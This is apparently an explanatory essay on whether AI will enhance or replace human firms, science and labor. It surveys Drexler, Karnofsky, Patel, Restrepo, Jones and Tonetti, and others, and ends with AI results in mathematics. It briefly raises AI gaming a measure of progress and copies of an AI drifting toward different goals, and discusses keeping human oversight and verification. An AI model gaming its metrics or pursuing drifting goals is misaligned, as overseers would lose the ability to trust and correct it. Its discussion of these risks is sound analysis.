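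In Coase's theory, firms grow when coordinating inside them gets cheaper, so Patel expects AI firms to be much larger than present ones. He doubts that a single firm would absorb the economy, because a firm's internal plans need outside correction through profits and losses. A company with no competitors could drift a long way from what customers want before anyone noticed. The principal-agent problem would also return at the top in a worse form, because the AI managers would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know no more than they do now.

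In North's terms, many of the rules would survive in this future, including property, prices and shareholders. But if firms like this did most of the producing, they would replace the players, meaning today's firms and their employees.

Pooling what the copies learn is the part of the design furthest from current AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that its lack of basic learning abilities makes it less productive. The perfect harmony between copies is also doubtful, because two copies that receive different instructions and see different customers could come to pursue different goals. Copies that agree may also be making the same mistake, which was Törnberg's worry about reviewers built on one model. Trials in which AI agents run small shops test a far more modest version of the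 idea.

### Automation without a chief executive

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, thought AI could automate research and production without anything like mega-Sundar. He called the alternative "comprehensive AI services" in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. One service might design proteins, another translate contracts, and another test software. Each does a bounded task with limited resources and delivers the result to whoever asked for it. Some services develop new ones. Together they could eventually do everything people can do, and do it better, without any single agent pursuing its own goals across all of them.

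Drexler started from how engineers develop AI. They collect data, propose designs, run tests and compare the results, and AI services can take over each of these jobs separately. Progress in AI can then speed up further progress without any one system rewriting itself, because the technology improves as a whole. Drexler accepted that people could build powerful general agents out of such services, but he argued that they don't have to do so to get the benefits.

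Karnofsky's PASTA could also be a collection of systems, each with its own source of revenue, but he imagines "manager" AIs that allocate work among the rest. Drexler leaves people and their organizations to direct more of the work. A cancer institute might use AI services to propose compounds, plan trials and analyze the results, while its board chooses the diseases and decides when to stop. AI would do nearly all the tasks, but the institute would still be recognizably in charge. Like the insurer whose agents handle all the claims, it would fall between enhancement and replacement.

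This middle position faces the same competition as the scientists in the imaginary research group. A manager who takes a day to decide which service to use next will be slower than a rival whose AI agent decides in a second. Drexler answered that oversight need not slow development, since people can set the goals and inspect the results without taking part in every step. This works as long as they can judge the results, which gets harder as the research gets more advanced.

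AI companies have since moved somewhat away from Drexler's picture by selling agents that plan long projects themselves. But an agent that spends two days on one assignment and then stops is still fairly close to a bounded service. Laws could also help keep agents bounded. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, defends using AI to speed up AI research but supports worldwide laws and norms to keep people in actual control of it.

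### What could keep people in the process?

Karnofsky considers full automation the weakest point in his case. If AI could do 99% of the work of research but could not run the experiments or get regulators to approve them, the last 1% might delay nearly everything. He admits he has not shown how AI would overcome each such obstacle.

Physical delays are the most obvious limit. Cells take time to grow, animal experiments can take months, and trials in people often take years. Sometimes the necessary data don't exist. Amodei notes that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence might do little more than help them build a bigger accelerator sooner.

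Amodei nevertheless predicts that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. More and better researchers could have realized this sooner, even with biological processes running at the same speed, and could have pursued many such ideas at once. Amodei is very skeptical that AI could produce a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

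Slow experiments weaken the pressure to remove people from research, even though they delay human and AI laboratories alike. In a three-year drug trial, dropping a one-week human review saves less than 1% of the time. Keeping people in charge therefore slows medicine very little, but it would slow software and mathematics proportionally more, because work in those fields involves much less unavoidable waiting.

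**Unwritten know-how** is harder to assess. Introducing an interview with the mathematician Terence Tao, Patel (*Terence Tao*, 2026) recalls that Copernicus's model, with its circular orbits around the sun, was less accurate than Ptolemy's older one. Copernicus's theory was still the better one, and it survived for a long time on judgment that nobody can fully put into words, let alone turn into a training exercise for AI.

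AI companies have responded by paying experts to demonstrate what they know. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that does this. A data company might hire a specialist in buying foreign companies with borrowed money to design a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI developers buy thousands of these simulations for their agents to practice in. This may well capture the know-how of a financier, who can recognize a good deal. It is less promising for discoveries like Copernicus's, because no expert in 1543 could have written reliable criteria for judging his theory.

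**Legal responsibility** protects people from being replaced in a different way. A court can fine a company or bar a doctor from practicing, but it has no obvious way to punish an AI system, so clients and regulators will often want a person to be responsible for the work. Amodei expects AI to help find ways around such constraints within ethical limits, for example by improving clinical trials or helping to create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen thinks legal and institutional constraints are more binding than Amodei does, so he expects slower progress. Amodei's best counterexample is the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months because they clearly worked.

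Even if Cowen is right, liability protects the role of the person who signs off on the work, but that person need not produce it. A scientist could answer for a paper that AI agents wrote, for example.

**A preference for human providers** could also slow the shift to AI producers. Karnofsky allows that AI systems as capable as people might still fail at some tasks because people don't instinctively trust them. Many patients will want a human nurse, and audiences may keep preferring human actors. But few people care who designed a solar panel, and most research and manufacturing happen out of the customer's sight. The preference could therefore keep many people employed even if AI systems became the main producers of science and most goods.

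### 2030 or 2040?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) did not expect any of this soon and was "moderately bearish" about the short term. AI companies were paying to train their models in one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel thought this made little sense if the companies were close to a system that could learn as a person does.

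By November 13, 2026, Patel had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thinks automated AI research would then fit so much progress into one year that AI would equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

Some of Patel's evidence comes from inside the AI companies. METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end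 of August.

METR's finding is weaker than it looks. invertedpassion notes that Anthropic withheld much of the data from the public report and was about to sell shares. Ball says some skeptics also pointed out that Anthropic's compute spending was growing even faster than its models' abilities, which could explain much of the gain.

The rest of Patel's argument is based on mathematics, where AI had just solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI research hardly needs that, because an AI company wants to know whether a change makes its models better and can measure this. Patel also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind LLMs, two years earlier. If so, a tireless system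 that connected existing ideas might have found it sooner.

One critic, Cindy Wu, answered that most of the difficulty is in defining a measure of progress that an AI can't game. Patel proposed several candidates, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Wu had also argued that producing good training data is hard to automate. Patel responded with a study, conducted with the Princeton student Jerry Han, of the first and largest stage of training. They found that better data explained more of the progress from 2019 to 2026 than better model designs did. But the data improved mainly through better filtering and better artificial text, and AI researchers can do that work without experts from other fields. This reasonably answers Wu's objection for AI research, but it doesn't show how much of the resulting ability would carry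 over to work with no good measure of success. Patel himself gives the example of video editing, a job that OpenAI's GPT-6 can't do.

Erdil, who helped develop the essay on automated firms and now works at Google DeepMind, expects slower change. In a debate that Patel hosted on November 27, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), his median date for full automation was 2040. He and the other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but each generation of AI uses them so much more efficiently that ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for such a long chain of improvements and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, and thinks AI companies are slightly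 more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

Patel's and Erdil's dates are ten years apart, but that gap overstates their disagreement because the dates are for different events. Patel is predicting what AI will be able to do, while full automation also requires people to put it to use throughout the economy, and some of the gap could be the time that takes. Erdil has probably changed his forecast, since Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil and Besiroglu opened under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades". In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50% but not far below, which places him between Erdil and Kokotajlo.

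Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Even Erdil's forecast for that year is ambitious, and includes AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and AI that can control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

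## What do growth models say decides the outcome?

How much a laundry-folding robot would add to total output depends on what else the economy needs and whether AI can supply that too. Economists study this with growth models, which use a few equations to describe how fast an economy's output can rise. The models show when production still needs people and what share of income people would earn. They don't include institutions such as universities or ministries, so they can't show which ones would survive.

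Much depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. Formally, it is the percentage by which they change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. At zero, production needs inputs in fixed proportions, so a car factory with spare wheels still can't build more cars without more engines. Between zero and one, more of one input always helps, but by less and less, and production stops without the other. Above one, either input can largely take the other's place, as butter and margarine can.

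An elasticity below one makes a task a weak link. The idea is older than modern AI. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts how Michael Kremer based a 1993 theory of development partly on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because rubber seals failed in the cold. Jones (2007), in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development*, used the idea that trouble at any one stage of production can spoil the rest to help explain why the richest countries have more than 50 times the income per person of the poorest. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied the idea to AI. They suggested that things that are essential but hard to improve may limit growth, however good people get at everything else.

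### Ten workers and ten tasks

Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5. Total output is then

$$Y = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{10} 0.1/Y_i},$$

where $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done. At first ten workers do one task each, every $Y_i$ is 1, and so is total output. Each worker earns 0.1.

AI then takes over nine of the tasks and does ten times as much of each. The sum in the formula falls to $9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.19$, so output rises to 5.3. The worker in the tenth task is no more productive than before but now earns about 53% of all income, because that task has become scarce compared with the others. If AI did an infinite amount of the nine tasks, output would still only reach 10, and nearly all the income would go to the worker. In both cases AI does 90% of the tasks, so it is the main producer by the share-of-tasks test but not by the share-of-income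 test.

In this calculation, nine people are left with nothing to do. If they all join the tenth task, its output also rises to 10, and total output is 10 instead of 5.3. With infinite machines, total output is 100 instead of 10. Finding new work for people can therefore matter as much as improving the AI.

When the machines are ten times as productive as the workers they replaced, the ten workers together earn 10% of an output of 10. That is 0.1 each, the same as before AI, so the owners of the machines get the entire gain. When the machines are infinitely productive, each worker earns 10, a hundred times as much. The workers do the same task in both cases, but they earn more in the second because their work is much scarcer relative to everything else.

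Jones applies this logic to individual jobs. Automating 75% of a radiologist's tasks can raise the radiologist's pay, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. A self-driving car does all of an Uber driver's tasks, so it lowers the driver's pay.

None of this holds if the elasticity is one or more. Agrawal and colleagues model scientific productivity as the product of productivity at four stages, which implies an elasticity of exactly one. Infinite productivity at any one stage then makes overall productivity infinite, as long as productivity at the other stages isn't zero.

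### How much would infinite software be worth?

Christopher Tonetti, Jones's colleague at Stanford, has worked with him on putting real numbers into such a model. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, begin with an extreme case, in which AI makes some group of tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changes. If those tasks earn a share $s$ of income today and the elasticity is $\sigma$, output grows by a factor of

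$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

Software is about 2% of the American economy. Work that a person could do remotely on a computer earns perhaps a third of all income, by Jones and Tonetti's rough estimate. The formula gives these increases in total output:

| Share of income earned by the infinitely productive tasks | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
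|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| One third (work done on a computer) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| One half | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 in their March 2026 draft. At that value, an infinite supply of office work would raise output by less than a fifth, about as much as nine years of growth at the usual 2%. Conversable Economist reports that the published version of Jones's essay *AI and Our Economic Future* gives a 19% gain when cognitive work is half of all inputs, which matches an elasticity of 0.2.

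The evidence for a low elasticity is fairly good. A pooled analysis of many earlier studies found an average elasticity between capital and labor of 0.3, and recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model these are upper limits, because some of the substitution they measure comes from automating new tasks. The history of computers also suggests a low elasticity. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, cheaper computing should have increased that share. But for most of that time computers were tools that someone had to operate, so this evidence may apply less to AI that also replaces the operator.

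The table also leaves out workers changing jobs. Suppose that office work, other work and capital each earn a third of income, and that all the office workers move into the other work and do it as well as the people already there. At an elasticity of 0.3, the gain rises from 19% to about 48%. Accountants would need time to retrain as electricians, so 19% is a better guide to the first few years and 48% to what might follow.

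### Seventy years of automation

Next, Jones and Tonetti ask how much automation has contributed to growth so far. In their model either workers or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once machines are cheaper. At the moment of the switch the two cost the same, so switching adds nothing to productivity by itself. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep getting better at the task faster than people would have. They write the growth of total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) as

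$$\widehat{TFP} = (\hat{Z} + \hat{\psi}_\ell) + s_K\,(\hat{\psi}_k - \hat{\psi}_\ell).$$

Here $\hat{\psi}_\ell$ and $\hat{\psi}_k$ are the rates at which people and machines improve at their own tasks, $s_K$ is capital's share of income, and $\hat{Z}$ covers everything else, such as better-quality products.

Productivity growth and capital's share come from government statistics. To separate the remaining quantities, Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks firms automate next use, on average, at least as much labor as the other tasks people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, which says that things people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for machines. If the tasks automated next are ones people find hard, they use a lot of labor because people take a long time over them.

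Jones and Tonetti also need to know how quickly firms automated tasks, which no agency records. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search the literature, list at least 100 essential tasks for a sector, and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks across American private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

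From this they calculate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. They also calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Machines would have kept getting better at one third of the tasks, but this would have achieved little because people would have done the other two thirds much as before.

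The 87% figure is uncertain. It falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134% with an elasticity of 0.5, which means that productivity would have shrunk. A bigger problem is that the estimated pace of automation comes from ChatGPT. If the true pace was half that, machines' minimum advantage over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. In their January draft, they called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results.

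### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on finding ideas, which improve machines a great deal and workers slightly. Better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more research. Because research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, automating production also automates research. New ideas also get harder to find as more are discovered.

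In one simulation by Jones and Tonetti, AI continues the past pattern of American business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with steady 2% growth. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the equations must stop being accurate at some point before then. Jones and Tonetti were surprised by how long growth took to explode in this simulation.

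Even in the slow simulation, growth eventually becomes fast. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the loop between automation and ideas with a number, Φ. Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if Φ is below one and explodes if it is above one. Φ is 2.06 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one, so close to one that growth would settle at 19% a year, though only in the very distant future. In the January draft, the loop in their main simulation was strong enough for an explosion. Estimates of past automation are too rough to reliably distinguish a Φ of 0.95 from one of 1.05, so the model is a poor guide to whether growth would ever explode. It is more informative about the next few decades, when growth in the slow simulation stays below 3% in every version.

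Jones and Tonetti have kept revising their numbers. They cut the simulated gain in incomes by 2060 from 19% in the January draft to 13% in March. In slides from May, Jones left the slow simulation almost unchanged but raised growth in the fast one to 13% a year by 2040. By July they seem to have lowered the elasticity to 0.2, judging by a critique on the blog Bayesian Investor.

Electric light, antibiotics and the internet transformed daily life, yet average American income has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones raises the pessimistic possibility that those inventions only kept growth from falling, and that AI may be the next to do so. He thinks it more likely that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but not the harms, because an attacker, such as someone using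 AI to hack the financial system, has to break only one link.

### Would the last weak links stay human?

Both simulations depend on how fast machines take over the tasks people still do, and critics mostly dispute that the past is a guide to that speed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, remarks that nothing in the January draft is particularly about AI. An economist would have recognized its basic parts ten years ago. Every new idea in the model improves all machines in the same fixed proportions, whereas a real company would direct its research at whatever was holding it back, because that would be most profitable. The model also doesn't allow AI to improve AI faster than it improves everything else. Coey suggests adding a stock of digital workers that investment can increase, which would weaken the main constraint on growth, the slow improvement of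 human labor. He acknowledges that proposing such extensions is far easier than building them.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which doing a task produces data that make machines better at that task and help them take over new ones. When elasticity is low, meaning that tasks can't easily replace each other, firms put more capital into the tasks with the least data, so those tasks catch up and the economy eventually automates everything. When elasticity is high, capital may instead go to the tasks that machines already do well, and automation could then stop at a small set of them. The low-elasticity result supports Coey's point that a weak link slows growth but also attracts the investment that removes it.

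Automating the last tasks that people do could still take a long time. In the same model, the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking, but each halving generally takes longer than the one before. Growth there still becomes explosive once capital can accumulate, while wages stagnate in the long run.

The speed of automation matters in other models too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's result with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which innovations in one field help other fields. In that model, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

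Bayesian Investor accepts the equations but disputes what goes into them. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many kinds of work. The blogger expects robots to match a typical worker at general labor by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. After that, something other than labor, such as energy, would be the weak link. The elasticity would still limit growth, but it would no longer keep people's share of income large.

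This objection depends on a forecast about robots, which no growth model can settle, but it does identify the assumption that matters most, which is that every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti list work they expect people to do for several more decades, including rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten, comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night and playing professional sports. Their model implies that dementia care and sports would hold back growth if nobody ever automated them, which the blogger doubts.

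### When compute can do every job

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo drops the assumption that all work is essential. He separates bottleneck work, without which growth would eventually stop, from supplementary work, which people value but whose supply can stay fixed without holding back growth. Energy, food, logistics, science and national security are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, literature, the courts and academic economics may be supplementary. He doesn't claim to know exactly where the boundary lies, and expects it to depend on what people in the future want.

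Restrepo, who has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025, assumes that AGI can do any job with a finite amount of compute and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He shows that under these assumptions the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, though people may keep doing some of it alongside the machines.

People wouldn't remain the only ones doing a bottleneck task indefinitely, even if they specialized in whatever they were least bad at and traded with AI that was better at everything. The amount of human work is fixed while compute keeps growing, so if people alone did the task, the economy would have more and more of everything else. Eventually it would be worth diverting some compute to the task, however inefficient that was. The same argument doesn't apply to supplementary work, which can stay in human hands.

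Once AI has mastered every task, compute and labor add together instead of multiplying each other's value. In the ten-task economy, suppose one unit of compute does as much as one worker at any task AI has mastered. While the tenth task needs people, all ten workers do it and compute does the other nine. When AI masters the tenth task, people and compute become interchangeable, and the economy spreads their combined effort evenly over all ten tasks.

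| Units of compute | Who can do the tenth task | Total output | Pay per worker | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | 1 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 990 | Only people | 55 | 3.0 | 55% |
| 990 | People or AI | 100 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 9,990 | Only people | 92.5 | 8.6 | 93% |
| 9,990 | People or AI | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1% |

As long as one task needs people, more compute raises both their pay and their share of income. Once AI can do that task, pay falls to what it was before there was any AI, and stays there however much compute the economy adds. With 990 units of compute, this change nearly doubles output and cuts each worker's pay by 97%.

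In Restrepo's general version, output approaches

$$Y = A\,(Q + H) + N,$$

where $Q$ is the amount of compute, $A$ is the output that one unit of compute adds, and $H$ is the work of the people who compete with AI, measured by the compute it would take to replace them. $N$ is the output from supplementary work that only people still do.

Wages stay above zero because compute is never free. A worker who can do what would otherwise take 50 units of compute saves the economy those units and can earn what they are worth. Someone in supplementary work earns less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise a firm would have done so. But these limits don't rise as the economy grows, so total wages stay bounded while output grows with compute, and labor's share of income tends to zero.

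The removal test also works with the additive form. When every step was necessary, removing either people or AI cut output by 100%, so the test couldn't show which was the main producer. In the third row of the table, removing the ten workers would cut output by 1% and removing the compute would cut it by 99%, so the shares add up to 100% and compute is the main producer. Restrepo makes the same point about the whole economy, which he says would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas in a world with AGI "we would not be missed."

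### Would people be worse off?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because otherwise some of them could move to a zone without AGI and produce as they used to. In the table, pay never falls below the original 0.1. But this minimum applies only to workers' total pay, so people with some skills could lose a lot. It is also based on pay before AI, so wages could still fall from the high level they might reach while people are the weak link.

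How painful the change is depends on whether compute or the method for automating a task arrives last. If AI can already do the task but compute is scarce, firms automate it gradually as compute gets cheaper, and wages move smoothly. If compute is plentiful but no one yet knows how to automate the task, wages can fall suddenly when someone finds a method, as they do between the second and third rows of the table.

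The guarantee also depends on compute and labor being the only scarce resources. Farmers in a zone without AGI would have to outbid data center operators for land. Restrepo replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy too. Even if it didn't, he adds, wages and rents together would not fall, and people own the land as well as their labor. But only landowners would receive those rents, so farmers who rent their land could still end up worse off.

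Work that people want from other people is a harder problem for the theory. Restrepo doubts that anyone would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. He treats that lack as a handicap that AI can overcome with enough compute. His argument works if patients want to get well, but it is weaker if they want another person to care about them. If no amount of compute could provide that, and people kept paying more for it as they got richer, wages could keep rising with output and labor's share of income would not have to fall to zero. Such work would be a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition, even though it resembles the hospitality and live performance that he expects to be supplementary.

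### Brains against data centers

Restrepo gives rough figures for how far the labor share could fall. It can't exceed people's share of all computing, counting brains as computers. He cites estimates that a human brain performs $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second, and a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could together perform about $10^{21}$, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Eight billion people perform at least $8 \times 10^{25}$, so by this measure they still did more than 99.99% of the world's computing. Even after a thousandfold increase, computers would have had only about 1%.

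In the long run, however, computing could reach $10^{54}$ operations a second, according to an estimate Restrepo takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Human brains would then account for less than one part in $10^{26}$ of the total. That share would remain negligible despite any plausible error in the estimates for brains, but the model gives no date for when this would happen.

Counting operations is also a crude way to compare people with machines. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than a person, using far fewer operations than a brain does. If AI can do most jobs with far fewer operations than a brain, compute could overtake human labor much earlier than these figures imply.

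### What changes when AI does the science?

Restrepo also considers AGI that can do all scientific work, as well as produce goods. In standard growth models, ideas get harder to find, so technology keeps improving at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing, which ultimately depends on population. With AGI, research depends on compute instead, so technology could keep improving steadily even while the population shrinks.

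If compute grows at a rate $g_Q$, output eventually grows at

$$g_Y = g_Q\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that compute grows by 20% a year and $\beta$ is 2. Output then grows by 30% a year, with 20 points from using more compute in production and 10 from the discoveries that make all compute more useful. Restrepo also finds that an economy that starts with little knowledge compared with its research capacity should favor science early on and shift compute toward production later.

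Growth of 30% a year would be extraordinary, but it isn't explosive in Restrepo's model because compute grows at a fixed rate, whatever AI discovers. If AI scientists designed better chips and built data centers faster, compute itself would speed up, and growth could keep accelerating as it does in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output is invested in more machines, which produce more output. The two models differ on explosive growth mainly because they make different assumptions about the supply of machines.

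AI could replace existing institutions as the main producer without explosive growth. In Restrepo's model, AI produces nearly all goods and discoveries while growth stays steady and predictable.

### Checking the work as the last human task

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think the weak link that will last longest is verification, the work of checking that a result is correct and does what people wanted. They argue that verification limits growth as AI gets cheaper. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly with more compute and data, while the cost of having a person check the result falls slowly because it depends on human time and experience.

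Suppose a report takes an engineer ten hours to write and one hour to check. If AI writes the reports, the engineer can approve ten in the time it used to take to write one. A better AI can't raise that number unless it also makes the reports quicker to check.

Catalini and colleagues sort work by the two costs. Work that is cheap to automate and affordable to check can safely go to AI. Work that is hard to automate but affordable to check stays with people, as does work that nobody can automate or check. The dangerous work is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. They think chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first because a user can judge each result in seconds. An agent that runs a project for months produces much more to check, and the consequences of its mistakes may take years to appear.

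Verification differs from the weak links in the other models because a firm can skip it. A firm can sell a report that nobody has checked, whereas a car without an engine doesn't drive. If competitors skip verification, Catalini and colleagues argue, careful firms face pressure to do the same, because each firm keeps the savings while others bear part of the risk. Measured output could then grow rapidly even though much of it is faulty or unwanted, which they call a "Hollow Economy". This would be hard to detect in the usual statistics, which count what firms sell.

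The number of people who can check the work may also shrink. People become experts by doing routine work early in their careers, and AI takes over that work first. Senior experts also help train the systems that replace them. Catalini and colleagues expect that in many firms, people will set the goal and approve the result, while machines do the work in between.

Their case depends on humans continuing to do the checking. Like Törnberg, they warn that AI systems may share blind spots, so one can't always be trusted to check another. This is a smaller problem for formal proofs than for most other work. Where machines can check reliably, checking is another task that AI can take over, and Restrepo's argument applies to it too.

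### Which quantities separate enhancement from replacement?

The elasticity, the number economists argue about most, determines how much a human weak link slows growth and how much the people in it earn, but not whether any such link remains. That depends on the share of bottleneck tasks that only people can do. Jones and Tonetti ran their simulations with this share ending at 3% and at zero. When it stays at 3%, people eventually earn nearly all the income and growth slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves are assumed to improve. When it reaches zero, capital earns everything and growth explodes.

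In the slow simulation, growth is almost identical in the two cases for the next 75 years, so an economy could be heading for replacement for decades without any sign of it in its growth rate.

The outcome also depends on how much compute there is relative to what it would take to do everyone's work. Even if AI could do every job, people would go on producing most of the output while compute was too scarce for AI to do most jobs. The other factor is how much human time it takes to check each unit of AI's work. If that time stays high and firms don't skip the checking, people remain necessary even when AI does everything else. They stop being necessary if checking time falls as fast as the cost of doing the work.

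Wages could show that AI is replacing people earlier than growth does. While work that only people can do limits output, their pay should rise as AI makes the rest of production cheaper. Once AI can do that work too, their pay should follow the price of the compute that would replace them. Economists can look for this change one occupation at a time.

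## What does mathematics show?

AI has gone further as a producer in mathematics than in any other field. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, it was only in July 2025 that one of the company's models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. By the end of November 2026, AI had solved or helped to solve two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. People contributed a great deal to some of the year's results and almost nothing to others.

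### From contest problems to open ones

The early claims were shaky. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

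In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set up a fairer test called First Proof. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reported that they gave AI one week to solve ten unpublished problems from their own research. OpenAI submitted attempts at all ten. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that, after hearing from experts, OpenAI considered at least five probably correct and accepted that another, which it had been confident about, was wrong. Its researchers had supervised the model to a limited extent, so the result doesn't quite show what AI could do alone. Scientific American reported that the organizers regarded the round as an experiment and planned a second round with tighter controls.

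In May an internal OpenAI model solved a famous open problem. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number is at most $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that the model refuted this by constructing sets of points with about $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs, where $\varepsilon$ is roughly $10^{-38}$. Although $\varepsilon$ is tiny, it stays fixed as $n$ grows, so the conjecture is false. Soon afterwards the mathematician Will Sawin improved the construction to raise the exponent to about 1.014. Nobody knows the true exponent, which could be as high as 4/3.

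In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten more problems, each open for at least a decade. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* puts the total computing cost at about $2,000.

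### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. The Millennium Prize problem about these equations is to determine whether a fluid that moves smoothly at first must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that the speed can grow without limit. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks and speeds up until the equations break down, although the total energy stays finite.

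OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's staff heard a rumor on September 1 that someone had solved two Millennium problems, so they tried a new internal model on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and other groups to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier version of the problem, for a fluid without viscosity or an outside force (the Euler equations), in about 50 hours.

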